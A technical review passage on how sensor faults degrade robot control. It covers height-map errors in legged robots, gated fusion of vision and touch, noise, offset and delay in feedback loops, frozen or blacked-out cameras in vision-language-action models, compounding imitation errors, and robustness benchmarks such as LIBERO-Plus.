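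*TravExplorer* (2026), a system for exploring buildings with several floors, tilts the robot's camera down to see what it might otherwise miss. It does this when an unexplored patch of floor is closer than a set distance, or when the camera picks up enough points below floor level, since these may belong to a descending staircase.

A lidar on the robot's head covers every direction horizontally but not vertically. The Unitree G1 humanoid in *Omnidirectional Humanoid Locomotion on Stairs via Unsafe Stepping Penalty* (2026) carries one with a field of view 360 degrees wide and 59 degrees high. If such a lidar were 1.2 metres above the ground and its view reached straight down to the feet, the top of its view would be 31 degrees below the horizontal, and it would cover no ground more than 2 metres away.

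Song, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Gait-Adaptive Perceptive Humanoid Locomotion with Real-Time Under-Base Terrain Reconstruction*, put a downward-facing depth camera under the body of a 1.65-metre humanoid. The robot's legs blocked part of the view, so they trained a network to fill in the missing ground. The network's height estimates were off by 2.64 centimetres on average, or 3.58 without the part of its training that taught it to find edges. The filled-in ground is an estimate based on terrain from the simulator. It works well for stairs, which are regular, but the image would not show an unexpected hole behind a leg.

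### Partial observability

Engineers call a situation partially observable when the observation does not determine the state of the world. Two different states, such as a floor that continues behind a ledge and a floor that ends there, can produce the same observation o. A controller that uses only o will choose its action in the same way in both cases, even if the robot should step forward in one and stop in the other.

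In such cases, the controller learns the response that works most often in training. If the floor continues behind nine out of ten ledges in the training data, stepping forward gives a small average error, so the controller learns to step. In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) acknowledge this weakness in their controller. When the sensors cannot measure the ground beyond a narrow cliff or stepping stone, the controller treats the surface as continuous, and the robot might step off and fall.

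Memory helps if an earlier observation contained the missing information. The controller can combine past observations into a belief state, an internal estimate of what it cannot currently observe. The memory has to cover the time between a patch of ground leaving the camera's view and the robot reaching it. With the level camera described above, that is about 0.9 seconds at a walking speed of 1 metre a second and almost 3 seconds at 0.3 metres a second. Song and colleagues note that controllers with forward-facing cameras and short image histories lose track of the ground beneath the robot when it slows down, stops or changes direction.

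### How height maps go wrong

Many walking robots keep a longer memory of the terrain in a height map, or elevation map, which is a grid around the robot with one height per cell. Software converts each depth image or lidar scan into points and places them in the grid using the robot's estimated position and tilt. The controller reads the heights from the grid.

Only a small part of the map matters at any moment. An error of a few centimetres at the next foothold can cause a fall, but an error elsewhere may do no harm. In *Watch Your Step*, Heyrman, Li and colleagues (2026) predicted a humanoid's next footholds from its joint readings and commanded speed, and gave the controller only small patches of the map around those footholds. The controller reached a given level of terrain difficulty in about a third of the training iterations needed with the full map.

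Errors in the robot's position estimate distort the map even when every depth reading is correct. The robot tracks its position by odometry, which adds up many small measured movements, so their errors accumulate into drift. If the estimate is off by a horizontal distance e on ground with slope m, the mapped height under a foot is wrong by about m · e. A drift of 5 centimetres causes an error of 1.5 centimetres on a 30 per cent slope. At the edge of a stair, the same drift can cause an error as large as the height of the step.

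Two-legged robots tolerate map errors less well than four-legged ones, which are more stable. *Now You See That* (2026) attributes misplaced footholds and falls to accumulated map errors, particularly during running, jumping and stair climbing. In the stair tests of *Learning Perceptive Humanoid Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2025), a humanoid with a conventionally trained controller placed its feet without allowing enough for its growing position errors, and eventually collapsed. The paper's own controller, designed for uncertain readings, chose footholds with a safety margin and climbed the stairs.

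Natural ground adds errors of its own. Miki and colleagues took ANYmal, a four-legged robot, through forests, caves and snow and recorded what its map contained:

- Snow has little texture and reflects strongly, so the stereo cameras sometimes measured no depth and left the map empty. At other times the map showed the top of the snow, and the legs sank below it.
- Tall grass appeared as solid ground.
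- The map holds only one height per cell, so an overhanging branch became a tall obstacle.
- A reflective metal floor appeared to contain a trench.
- Slipping feet upset the odometry, which assumes that a foot on the ground stays where it is. The map then shifted.

A height map can miss water because a puddle is as flat as the floor around it. A car similarly cannot measure the depth of a flooded road from the water's surface. *What the Elevation Map Cannot See* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a Unitree G1 on floors with boxes, fallen bottles, phones and spills. A phone is 14 millimetres thick, less than the typical error of about 18 millimetres that Tsai's curve gives for a depth camera at 2 metres. One controller used only depth and another also used colour images, and each had five trials on each of three floors. The depth-only robot touched a phone or spill in all 15 trials, while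 the one with colour did so in two. The robot with colour completed 8 of the 15 routes without touching anything, falling or leaving the corridor, and the depth-only robot completed none.

Adding colour solved only part of the problem in their simulations. On uneven ground, the depth-only controller succeeded in 9.4 per cent of attempts, the one with colour in 50.6 per cent, and one with perfect maps of both height and hazards in 93.6 per cent. Colour cut contacts with phones and spills from 21.1 to 6.1 per cent of attempts, but contacts with boxes and crates, which a height map shows clearly, fell only from 27.8 to 24.7 per cent. Contact rates look much lower in simulation partly because each attempt ended at the first contact, so the robot often never reached the later hazards. The simulator also did not model slipping on a spill, so the tests counted contacts but not their consequences.

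The ground's colour can also be misleading. *CART* (2026) gives the example of snow over grass, where the ground's appearance does not match how it behaves underfoot. Its controller learns whether the forces and movements of the legs agree with what the camera shows, and adjusts the robot's speed and body height. Loose, sandy ground is difficult to detect with a camera, so *Proprioceptive Safe Active Navigation and Exploration for Planetary Environments* (Jiang, Qian and Liu, 2026) assesses it through the legs alone, although they can only test ground the robot is already standing on.

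### Weighing vision against touch

Before 2022, the most robust walking controllers relied on proprioception alone, without cameras, so the robot had to bump into each obstacle to detect it. This was reliable but slow. Miki and colleagues built a controller that could use a height map when it was accurate and rely on proprioception when it was not.

The controller was trained in a simulator in two stages. A "teacher" controller first learned to walk with perfect information about the terrain, friction and outside forces. A "student" then learned to copy the teacher's actions from joint readings and a deliberately corrupted height map. The map had ordinary noise in 60 per cent of training runs, large offsets like those from drift or soft ground in 30 per cent, and enough noise to make it useless in 10 per cent. The student also had to reconstruct the true terrain, so it could not ignore the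 map.

The student weighs the two sources with a learned gate:

b = g(b′) + α · v

Here b′ is a preliminary belief based on the joint readings, the map and the network's memory, g is a small network, and v is the information from the map. The gate α has one number for each element of v, ranging from 0, which blocks the element, to 1, which lets it through. The network calculates α from b′, so a foot that lands lower than the map predicts can reduce the map's influence.

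The researchers then tried to mislead the robot. After its foot sank into a foam block that looked solid, it lowered its estimate of the ground's height. It walked towards a transparent acrylic block as if the floor were flat, hit the block, raised its estimate and climbed over. With its sensors covered, it bumped into the first stair, adjusted its steps and got up, then landed hard on its front feet on the way down. It detected each error by touch, which is safe only if the robot can survive the contact.

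Vision still made a large difference. The earlier controller, which had no vision, often failed at 20-centimetre steps, while the new one reliably climbed steps of up to 30.5 centimetres and walked twice as fast on flat ground, at 1.2 metres a second. Using the new controller, ANYmal also completed a 2.2-kilometre mountain hike in 78 minutes without falling.

### What newer walking robots can do without sight

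Work since 2025 has moved to humanoids and harder terrain, where a missed step is more likely to cause a fall. In *VB-Com*, Ren, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained one controller with a height map and a blind one without it. A separate network uses joint readings to estimate how well each controller is likely to perform, and the robot switches to the blind controller when the estimates drop.

Ren and colleagues sent a simulated humanoid over gaps and hurdles and around obstacles while they added noise to its terrain map. The controller that used the map completed 73.6 per cent of its goals with no added noise and 48.7 per cent at the highest noise level. A blind controller, which did not use the map, completed 83.8 per cent, more than the other controller managed even with a clean map. The researchers suggest that the map was too short. It reached 85 centimetres ahead and the gaps were up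 to 80 centimetres wide, so at the widest gaps the robot had to be within 5 centimetres of the edge before the map showed the other side.

The switching system completed between 82 and 85 per cent of goals at every noise level, about the same as the blind controller. With a clean map, it was in collision for 1.50 per cent of its time steps, compared with 2.57 per cent for the blind controller, but this advantage disappeared at the highest noise level. Switching also came too late to prevent the first contact. When a person walked quickly towards the real robot, the map did not update in time, and the robot moved aside only after a collision.

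*CAP* (2026) uses a single controller for clear and poor views. One part of its network learns to reconstruct a clean depth image from a corrupted one, and another estimates the body's motion from the joint readings. In tests, a Unitree G1 ran five trials on each of four courses under each camera condition. It succeeded in all 20 trials with a clear camera and 19 of 20 with a partly covered one. With the camera fully covered, it climbed the stairs in all five trials but failed all 15 on the platform, the gap and the mixed course.

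These failures seem to conflict with the results in *VB-Com*, where the blind controller crossed most of its obstacles. Training probably explains much of the difference. *VB-Com* trained its blind controller on gaps and hurdles, where it learned to take a long recovery step after missing its footing. *CAP* left complete camera failure out of the training on platforms, gaps and hurdles, so its controller never practised crossing them blind. *VB-Com* also warns that the long step may fail if there is nowhere suitable to land.

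In *Quadruped Obstacle Avoidance and Footstep Planning with Distributed Low-cost Time-of-Flight Sensors* (2026), a four-legged ANYmal robot climbed an outdoor staircase in all 10 trials with depth cameras and in all 10 with small distance sensors spread over its front. Without either, and using its standard controller with no further training, it failed at the first 15-centimetre step in all three attempts. However, Miki and colleagues' robot had climbed stairs with its sensors covered.

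In *STEP*, Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how much terrain type matters. They trained a humanoid controller to predict its camera data from its joint readings, its joint readings from its camera data, and the effect of its next action. They then froze the depth image in simulation, so the controller kept receiving the last frame.

| Terrain in simulation | Success with a frozen depth image | Same network without the prediction training |
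|---|---|---|
| Stairs up | 100% | 88.5% |
| High platform | 89.1% | 71.2% |
| Stairs down | 84.5% | 76.9% |
| Gap | 0% | 0% |
| Stepping stones | 0% | 0% |

Unseen stairs are easier to handle than unseen gaps because stairs repeat, so once a foot has hit one step, the height of the next is predictable. Lyu and colleagues had a real humanoid climb and descend 15-centimetre stairs backwards, with no view to the rear, and it succeeded in all 20 trials. In the sequence they show, one foot hits a step at the start, and the robot takes the later steps without a collision. With a gap, the first sign is a foot coming down on nothing.

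On such terrain, a controller needs information about which parts of its map are missing. *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* (Zhang, Klemm and colleagues, 2026) adds an uncertainty value to every point of the height map. Hidden ground then appears as highly uncertain instead of flat, and the controller trains with these values. This addresses the weakness Miki and colleagues described at cliffs, where their controller had no explicit measure of uncertainty to make it move more cautiously.

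### Surroundings that mislead the position estimate

Slipping feet are only one cause of drift. Visual odometry finds distinctive points in one camera image, looks for them in the next and calculates the camera's movement from how they shifted. A blank wall has few such points. A long, smooth corridor causes a similar problem for lidar, because its parallel walls produce the same scan wherever the robot is along them. The lidar can still measure the distance to each wall, but not how far the robot has travelled. Wheel sensors can measure that distance, provided the robot detects when to rely on them.

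A motion sensor can also track the robot's position during a gap in other sensor data, but only briefly. If its acceleration reading has a constant bias b, the position error after t seconds is ½ · b · t². A bias of 0.01 metres per second squared causes an error of 2 centimetres after 2 seconds and 32 centimetres after 8.

In *Don't Fool Me Twice*, Ravie, Jong and colleagues (2026) tested a way for a robot to learn which surfaces disrupt its position estimate. They drove a 40-centimetre-wide wheeled robot through a 2.5-metre-wide corridor and placed plain bedsheets near the turns. The robot estimated its position from a colour-and-depth camera and a motion sensor. When it turned, it faced the wall at close range, so a sheet could fill much of its view.

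The system monitors the uncertainty that the odometry software reports for its estimate. When this exceeds a threshold set during an undisturbed run, the system sends the camera image and a description of the problem to a vision-language model, which names an object as the likely cause. The system then stores the object's visual features and models how the disturbance spreads around it. When the robot encounters a similar surface, the planner penalizes paths through the surrounding area and chooses one that keeps more of the useful parts of the scene in view.

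Ravie and colleagues compared an ordinary planner with the same planner plus their system. The figures are averages over 40 successful trials, with the spread after the ± sign.

| Measure | Ordinary planner | With the learned hazard map |
|---|---|---|
| Share of matched points consistent with one movement | 0.28 ± 0.23 | 0.45 ± 0.20 |
| Reported position uncertainty | 2.60 ± 2.23 | 1.04 ± 1.75 |
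| Time with a degraded estimate (seconds) | 8.33 ± 7.62 | 3.70 ± 6.66 |

All three averages improved, but the spreads are wide and the table leaves out failed trials. The tests included no runs without the sheets, so it is unclear how much of the trouble the sheets caused. The uncertainty is the software's own estimate, not a measured position error. The planner in these tests was hand-written, but a learned controller that reads a height map built from the same odometry would be affected by the same errors. Because the system learns from its own disturbances, the robot has to encounter each new kind of misleading surface at least once before it can avoid it.

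## How a bad reading becomes a wrong action

A wrong sensor reading can do damage only once the controller turns it into a movement. The amount of damage depends on the kind of error, how strongly the controller reacts to it, and whether it can use later readings to correct the result. Even a model that represents the robot's position as a single number shows much of this.

### A one-line model of the control loop

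Suppose a gripper should be at position 0 but is at x. At each time step the controller reads the position with an error n and moves the gripper back by a fraction k of the reading. Engineers call k the gain.

x(t+1) = x(t) − k · (x(t) + n)

With perfect readings and a gain of 0.2, the gripper covers a fifth of the remaining distance at each step. A gain of 1 takes it to the target in one step. Above 1 it overshoots, and above 2 each overshoot is larger than the last, so the loop is unstable.

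If n is random noise with variance σ² (the average squared error), the gripper never quite settles. Squaring both sides of the equation and averaging gives P = (1 − k)²P + k²σ², where P is the variance of the gripper's position in the long run. The solution is

P = kσ² / (2 − k)

At a gain of 0.2, the gripper's typical error is a third of the sensor's. The two are equal at a gain of 1, and at 1.5 the gripper's error is 1.7 times the sensor's. MIT's course *Dynamic System Modeling and Control Design* also warns that high gains can make a feedback system more sensitive to noise. A low gain in effect averages many readings, but it makes the robot react slowly.

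With a constant offset b, by contrast, the gripper stops where the reading is zero, which is at x = −b whatever the gain. A higher gain only gets it to the wrong place sooner. Integral action, the textbook cure for a lasting error, does not fix this. The controller adds up past errors and keeps pushing until no error is left. Lecture slides from LTH, the engineering faculty of Lund University, give a short proof that a stable loop of this kind can settle only where its error is zero. But the sensor measures that error with the same offset, so the gripper still ends up at −b.

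Delayed readings can make the control loop unstable. If the reading is one step old, the loop becomes x(t+1) = x(t) − k · x(t−1). Substituting x(t) = zᵗ gives z² − z + k = 0. The two roots multiply to k, so the swings die out only if the gain k is below 1, half the limit for fresh readings. At exactly 1, a gripper that starts one centimetre off goes through 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1 and then repeats. Two steps of delay lower the limit to about 0.62, and five steps lower it to 0.28. Delay also amplifies the effect of noise. At a gain of 0.8, one step of delay raises the error variance P from 0.67σ² to 2.57σ². A controller tuned to react quickly to fresh images can therefore start to swing when its images arrive late, even if every image is perfect.

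### Why offsets get through a cautious controller

A learned controller has no single number k, but researchers can measure something close to it by shifting a reading and recording how far the action moves. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026) does this for controllers trained on demonstrations with noisy object positions. Such a controller learns to combine the reading with a guess based on the arm's own state. The guess is informative because in a demonstration the arm heads for the object. If the guess has error variance V and the reading has noise variance s², the controller moves its estimate from the guess towards the reading by the fraction

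α = V / (V + s²)

On the Can task with 12 millimetres of noise, one type of controller had a sensitivity α of 0.25, so a reading that was off by 12 millimetres shifted its estimate by only 3 millimetres. Using V measured at one noise level, the formula predicted ten other sensitivities across two tasks and four new noise levels.

This protection did not last once the controller was moving the arm itself. An offset shifts the arm a little at the first step. The next estimate starts from the shifted arm, and the controller again moves part of the way towards the wrong reading. In the one-line model with α as the gain, if the arm followed each estimate exactly, a 12-millimetre offset would shift the aim by 3 millimetres after one step, 9 after five and 11 after ten. The real controllers were more complicated, but in all 15 that passed the study's checks, the aim moved by a larger share of the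 offset than α alone would give. Controllers that discounted their readings more also succeeded less often. Testing a controller on single recorded images can therefore make an offset look much less harmful than it is.

If one camera places both the gripper and the cup two centimetres too far left, the errors cancel and the distance between them is still right. But if the arm gets its own position from elsewhere, such as its joint angles, the gripper misses. *Active Observation for Robust Visual Servoing in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes a two-armed system that steers by the measured gap between gripper and target. When the researchers made it estimate the two positions separately, through the joints of each arm, the error at the moment of grasping rose from 6.6 to 14.5 millimetres.

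Cancellation may also explain a surprisingly mild result in *VersaCamVLA* (2026). This VLA receives each camera's position and angle along with the images. When the researchers gave it wrong values, with errors of typically 20 millimetres and 2 degrees per axis that stayed fixed throughout an attempt, average success fell only from 52.56 to 52.13 per cent. The images were unchanged, so they still showed the gap between gripper and object. The test did not cover a camera that has physically moved, which would change the images too.

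### Acting on an old image

An old image matters most when something in it has moved. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VLALagBench*, measured this with simulated arms and targets that travelled round a closed path. The arm received 20 commands a second and carried out five actions from each chunk. They define staleness as the average time between taking an image and carrying out an action based on it, which in control steps is

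(H − 1)/2 + L

where H is the number of actions carried out per chunk and L is the computing delay. With H = 5, even an instant network works with images that are on average two steps, or 100 milliseconds, old. A computing delay of 100 milliseconds doubles that.

With targets moving at 10 centimetres a second, this delay cut the success rate of π0.5, a widely used VLA, from 71.5 to 40.5 per cent for setting a bowl down on a moving plate, but only from 86.5 to 74 per cent for grasping a moving bowl. Each figure comes from 200 attempts. With almost motionless targets, even a 200-millisecond delay changed the success rate by only a few percentage points.

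Precision explains part of the difference. The bowl has to land within a zone 3 centimetres wide, and the plate travels 2 centimetres in 200 milliseconds. Dropping a package into a moving basket is more forgiving because the opening is 12.2 centimetres wide. Delay also reduced success on this task, because the arm stood still while the network computed. At 200 milliseconds, these pauses cut the arm's average approach speed by 34 per cent, so it fell behind the basket. When Wen and colleagues let the arm keep moving during the computation, success at that delay rose from 48.5 to 81.5 per cent, although the images were no fresher on average. Another model, GR00T N1.7, gained only two points from the same change. Pauses caused by a slow network can therefore lead to failures that look like the effect of stale images.

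Other tests found no such harm. *vla.cpp* (2026), which describes software for running VLAs, added up to two seconds of delay before each action chunk on a two-armed ALOHA task, and the controller still succeeded in nine or ten out of ten attempts. With only ten attempts per setting, the test could have missed a moderate loss. The delay would also do little harm if nothing in the scene moved while the arms waited.

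A controller can partly correct for an old image if it also receives the image's age as an input. In *RAVEL*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained the action-producing part of a VLA on deliberately old images, along with their ages. The system succeeded in 44.06 per cent of attempts at simulated moving-object tasks. Adding a small network that supplied the current image raised this to 46.94 per cent. Both results depend on knowing the delay, which a camera that has silently frozen does not report.

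### Frozen and black images

Suppose the reading in the one-line model freezes at its starting value, x(0). The controller then makes the same move at every step, and the position after t steps is x(0) · (1 − kt). With a gain of 0.2, the gripper's first move is correct. The gripper reaches the target after five steps but keeps moving, and after 15 steps it is twice as far away as when it started, on the other side.

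Suh, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Blackout vs. Freeze*, found a similar pattern in π0.5 and GR00T. In simulated tasks, they blacked out or froze either a camera overlooking the scene or one on the robot's wrist. They compared movements by cosine similarity, which is 1 for movements in the same direction, 0 for movements at right angles and −1 for movements in opposite directions. With the wrist camera frozen, the median similarity between the robot's commands and normal ones was 0.99 to 1 for the first 20 steps, about a second, but close to zero between 2.5 and 4 seconds. A blackout could change the direction of movement immediately.

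Freezing a camera's image also reduced task success more than blacking it out. With the scene camera black, π0.5 succeeded in 28.9 per cent of attempts and GR00T in 51.6 per cent, but with it frozen neither exceeded 9.3 per cent. Faults in the wrist camera lowered success further, to about 12 to 13 per cent when it was black and at most 3.6 per cent when it was frozen.

The side effects differed even more. These figures are for π0.5 on one group of tasks, with 150 attempts per condition and a fault in the wrist camera from the start:

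| Outcome (share of attempts) | Black image | Frozen image |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 21.3% | 0% |
| Another object moved by more than 2 cm | 5.3% | 42.7% |
| Contact force above 100 newtons for at least a quarter of a second | 0% | 36.0% |

When the wrist camera failed after the gripper had closed, both π0.5 and GR00T dropped the object more often with a black image than with a frozen one. The difference was small (4 against 2 per cent for π0.5) when the models received readings of the gripper's position, angle and finger opening. With a black image, versions trained without those readings dropped the object in 28.7 per cent of attempts for π0.5 and 42.7 per cent for GR00T.

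Suh and colleagues then tested whether the contents of the old image caused the wild movements. They replaced the network's encoding of the frozen scene image with an average over normal training images, which contains no information about where anything is. In the version of π0.5 without the gripper readings, the share of steps in which a joint exceeded its speed limit fell from 3.98 to 0.03 per cent. This is good evidence that the arm was responding to an outdated scene. When the image was black, the same replacement in the version with the gripper readings raised success from 22.7 to 64.7 per cent, but it also raised the share of attempts in which the arm disturbed other objects from 6.7 to 13.3 per cent.

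A second camera does not necessarily make up for the loss. When the researchers hid only the objects from the wrist view, success fell to between 0 and 2.7 per cent, although the scene camera still showed them. On a real WidowX arm that had to put a block in a bowl, π0.5 succeeded in all ten trials with normal images, nine with a black scene camera and five with a frozen one. It failed every trial when the wrist camera was black or frozen. In two of the nine successes with a black scene camera, the arm touched something it should not have, which the success rate does not show.

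### How mistakes compound

The one-line model assumes that the controller reacts equally well wherever the gripper is, so it leaves out compounding mistakes. The result that these can grow with the square of the number of steps goes back to Ross and Bagnell's *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the bound as

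J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε

J(π) is the controller's expected total cost over T steps, and J(π\*) is the demonstrator's. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1. The error rate ε is the probability that the controller picks a different action from the demonstrator, averaged over the situations the demonstrator encounters.

In the worst case, one mistake puts the robot in an unfamiliar situation and every later step goes wrong. An example is a 100-step task with an average error rate of 0.001 per step. If a first mistake is equally likely at each step, the robot will get about 4.9 steps wrong on average. If all the risk falls on the first step, that step has a 0.1 probability of failing. If it fails, all 100 steps go wrong, so the average is 10. This equals the bound T²ε, where T is the number of steps and ε is the error rate, so the bound cannot be tightened without further assumptions.

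If the robot can recover, the bound becomes J(π\*) + uTε, where u is how much one wrong action adds to J when the demonstrator takes over afterwards. With u = 1, the bound in the example falls from 10 wrong steps to 0.1. The value of u is small when a car is slightly off the centre of its lane, but it can be as large as T when a robot drops a glass, and the bound then grows with T² again. The error rate ε here must be measured in situations the controller itself gets into, so a developer cannot get it from a test on recorded demonstrations.

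Ross and colleagues designed a training method, DAgger, to achieve that kind of recovery. The developer runs the controller, asks the demonstrator for the right action in each situation the controller reached, adds these examples to the data and trains again. In *An Invitation to Imitation*, Bagnell (2015) describes a driving game where a controller trained by plain imitation left the road three or four times a lap, however much data it received. With the same number of examples, DAgger soon reduced these failures to nearly zero. In *Recova* (2026), DAgger raised the average success of robot arms from 23.8 to 77.5 per cent, and separately trained recovery skills raised it to 87.5 per cent.

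Degraded input can increase both ε and u. An error rate measured on clear images is a poor guide to the error rate in fog. If fog raised it from 0.001 to 0.01, the bound in the example would rise from 10 to 100. The task has only 100 steps, so the bound would then guarantee nothing. Recovery also gets harder, because the robot has to detect that it is off course before it can return. The theory also assumes that the controller knows its situation. In practice, the person correcting the robot may see an obstacle that does not show up in the camera images, and the controller cannot learn to avoid it from those images.

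Counting mistakes works for choices such as "left" or "right", but not for continuous actions, where a steering angle of 3.01 degrees instead of 3 would count as a complete error. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, instead measured how far actions and positions differ, and proved that this error can grow exponentially with the number of steps. This can happen even if the robot is stable by itself and the demonstrator is smooth and predictable, as long as the imitator is also smooth and predictable. The proof shows that such systems exist, but not that most robots behave this way. As an example of how errors build up, if a controller adds an error of 1 millimetre at each of 100 steps and the control loop shrinks existing errors by 10 per cent a step, the total levels off at 10 millimetres. If the loop leaves existing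 errors unchanged, the total is 10 centimetres. If it enlarges them by 10 per cent a step, the total would reach about 138 metres if nothing stopped the robot first.

### Whether long action chunks help

Carrying out several actions before checking the sensors again can keep a robot's errors from growing exponentially. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, for sufficiently long sequences of actions, or chunks, and robots that are stable without the learned controller's feedback. Many arms are close to stable in this sense because a fast low-level controller holds them to each commanded position. A learned controller that reacts to every reading can destabilise such an arm, and chunks give it fewer chances to react. For less stable robots, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding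 noise to the demonstrator's actions so that the recordings include corrections.

Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, agree that compounding errors matter but found a more important reason why chunks work. Human demonstrators rely on memory, for example of how long they have already paused, while most controllers receive only one or two recent images. A chunk lets the controller continue a plan despite this missing history. When the researchers used demonstrations that depended only on the current situation, frequent checking tended to work best. Training against compounding errors had a much smaller effect on a furniture-assembly task. Long chunks no longer helped when the controller had a long enough history. Zhang and colleagues had found a benefit from chunks even without the memory problem. Zeng and colleagues suspect that too little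 training data, or a demonstrator that succeeded only about 70 per cent of the time, may explain that result.

Chunk length changes which sensor faults do harm. With five actions per chunk, the controller uses only one image in five, so most single-frame glitches have no effect, but a glitch in an image it does use affects all five actions. A long-lasting fault affects every chunk, and longer chunks delay any correction. In one set of tests in *vla.cpp*, the controller succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts with 16-action chunks but only 19 of 50 with 50-action chunks.

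### Following an error through a planner

Errors pass through several stages inside a controller, and some stages are more vulnerable than others. In VLAs, work on the StableVLA model suggests that the connection between the vision encoder and the language model is vulnerable. *Beyond Task Success* (Lee and Zhang, 2026) traces errors stage by stage through a different kind of controller, a world-model planner. The planner encodes recent images as lists of numbers, predicts how these would change under many possible action sequences, and chooses the sequence whose predicted result is closest to an image of the goal.

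They applied ten artificial degradations to a planner called DINO-WM, which had to move a drawer in simulation. Five changed the look of the image: low light, overexposure, motion blur, a temporary blocked patch and water drops. The other five changed its timing: random frame loss, a stale earlier frame, a stale latest frame, and delays of five and ten steps. Each condition used the same 50 tasks as the clean test, and the goal image always stayed clean. They took four measurements:

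- **Representation:** how far the degradation shifted the encoded image, where 1 is the change over one normal step.
- **Prediction:** how much of the initial difference remained in the predicted future when the planner used the same actions with clean and degraded images.
- **Planning:** where the best plan under clean images ranked among the same 300 candidates under degraded ones.
- **Outcome:** whether the robot completed the task.

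A large shift at the start often faded, while a smaller one could last.

| Degradation | Shift in representation | Share left in prediction | Median rank of the clean-best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low light | 1.384 | 0.054 | 1 |
| Overexposure | 2.224 | 0.083 | 1 |
| Random frame loss | 0.463 | 0.045 | 1 |
| Stale earlier frame | 0.790 | 0.037 | 1 |
| Stale latest frame | 0.792 | 0.571 | 19 |

In the two stale-frame conditions, the planner received either A, A, C or A, B, B instead of the last three frames, A, B, C. The representation shifted by almost the same amount in both cases, but losing the latest frame left about 15 times as much error in the prediction. Even when only the middle frame was replaced, the clean-best plan was no longer ranked first in 22 of 50 tasks. Random frame loss was mild partly because of luck. Each new frame had a 40 per cent chance of being dropped, but the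 latest frame was missing in only 21 tasks when the planner used it. Longer delays did more harm to planning. The clean-best plan fell to a median rank of 32 with a five-step delay and 89.5 with a ten-step delay.

The changes in planning did not match the changes in task success. The robot completed 60 per cent of tasks with clean images. It completed 52 per cent in low light and 50 per cent with overexposure, although planning had barely changed in those two conditions, and 66 per cent with either delay. A drop of eight percentage points is four tasks out of 50, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in success included zero in all ten conditions. The main test therefore cannot show that any of the degradations reduced success, that any was harmless or that delay helped. It also cannot explain why large changes in planning did not reduce success. Several different plans may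 open the same drawer, or the robot may have corrected a poor first plan later, but Lee and Zhang did not separate these possibilities.

Changes to the image's appearance may cause more failures than changes in timing. Pooled across conditions, appearance changes turned 32 of 150 clean successes into failures, compared with 4 of 150 for timing changes. But each total counts the same 30 successful tasks five times, so it represents far fewer than 150 independent tests.

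A smaller test with a cube suggests that delay can look harmless because in some tasks the planner never uses a delayed image. Each planner was tested only on tasks it had solved with clean images. With a ten-step delay, DINO-WM solved 14 of 17 tasks, but only 9 of the 12 in which it used delayed images. A second planner, LeWM, solved 12 of 15, but only 2 of the 5 in which it used them. The two planners also had different weaknesses. Low light left DINO-WM with 8 successes out of 17 and LeWM with 2 out of 15, while motion blur shifted DINO-WM's representation by 4.69 and LeWM's by only 0.142.

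## How much performance robots lose, and how much training restores

Researchers measure how much a sensor fault lowers performance by running a controller on the same tasks with and without the fault and comparing the success rates. Many who work on robot arms use LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks.

### The LIBERO tasks and their severity levels

LIBERO has 40 tasks in four suites of ten. In every LIBERO-Spatial task, the arm puts a black bowl on a plate, but the bowl starts in a different place, such as on the stove or next to a cookie box. LIBERO-Object changes which item goes into a basket, and LIBERO-Goal changes the goal, such as opening a drawer or putting a wine bottle on a rack. Most LIBERO-Long tasks have several steps, such as turning on a stove and then putting a coffee pot on it. The simulator checks whether the arm has completed the task. Several VLAs now succeed in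 more than 95 per cent of attempts, so researchers learn more by disturbing the tasks than by running them unchanged.

Researchers usually grade a disturbance by severity. ImageNet-C, a set of image corruptions first made to test image classifiers, has five levels for each type. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses three. Its motion blur smears each point over 5, 9 or 15 pixels, and its occlusion covers 10, 20 or 40 per cent of the image. Even the strongest blur is realistic for a wrist camera. A camera with a 60-degree field of view and an image 256 pixels wide, moving at half a metre a second past a cup 30 centimetres away, smears the cup over about 15 pixels during a 40-millisecond exposure.

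Two corruptions at the same level may differ in how common or harmful they are. LIBERO-Plus, a larger set of disturbed LIBERO tasks, defines its five difficulty levels differently, by how many of four reference models solved each task, from all four at level 1 to none at level 5. The average score of those four models falls from level to level by definition, so the drop isn't evidence of how stronger corruption affects performance.

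### The cost of a moved camera, changed light and blurred images

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten VLAs under seven kinds of change. Three of them affect what the cameras record:

- **Camera:** the camera overlooking the scene moves up to twice as far away, shifts around the scene or turns by 2 to 10 degrees.
- **Light:** the colour, direction, highlights or shadows change.
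- **Noise:** filters add motion blur, defocus, zoom blur, fog or the distortion of textured glass. Despite the name, none of these is the random noise that a camera produces in the dark.

The other four are the background, the layout of objects, the arm's starting pose and the wording of the instruction. These are the success rates of seven of the models:

| Model | Unchanged | Light | Noise | Camera |
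|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 85.8% | 76.7% | 59.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3% | 68.2% | 51.4% | 16.8% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 79.6% | 79.4% | 15.8% |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 73.0% | 75.8% | 66.4% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 59.1% | 25.3% | 4.3% |
| Nora | 87.9% | 31.0% | 17.6% | 4.0% |
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 4.4% | 19.3% | 1.1% |

Of these three changes, moving the camera did the most harm to all seven models, even though the images stayed sharp. It introduces a systematic error because every object appears in a different part of the image than in training. A controller that has learned to turn image positions directly into arm movements will then reach for the wrong place.

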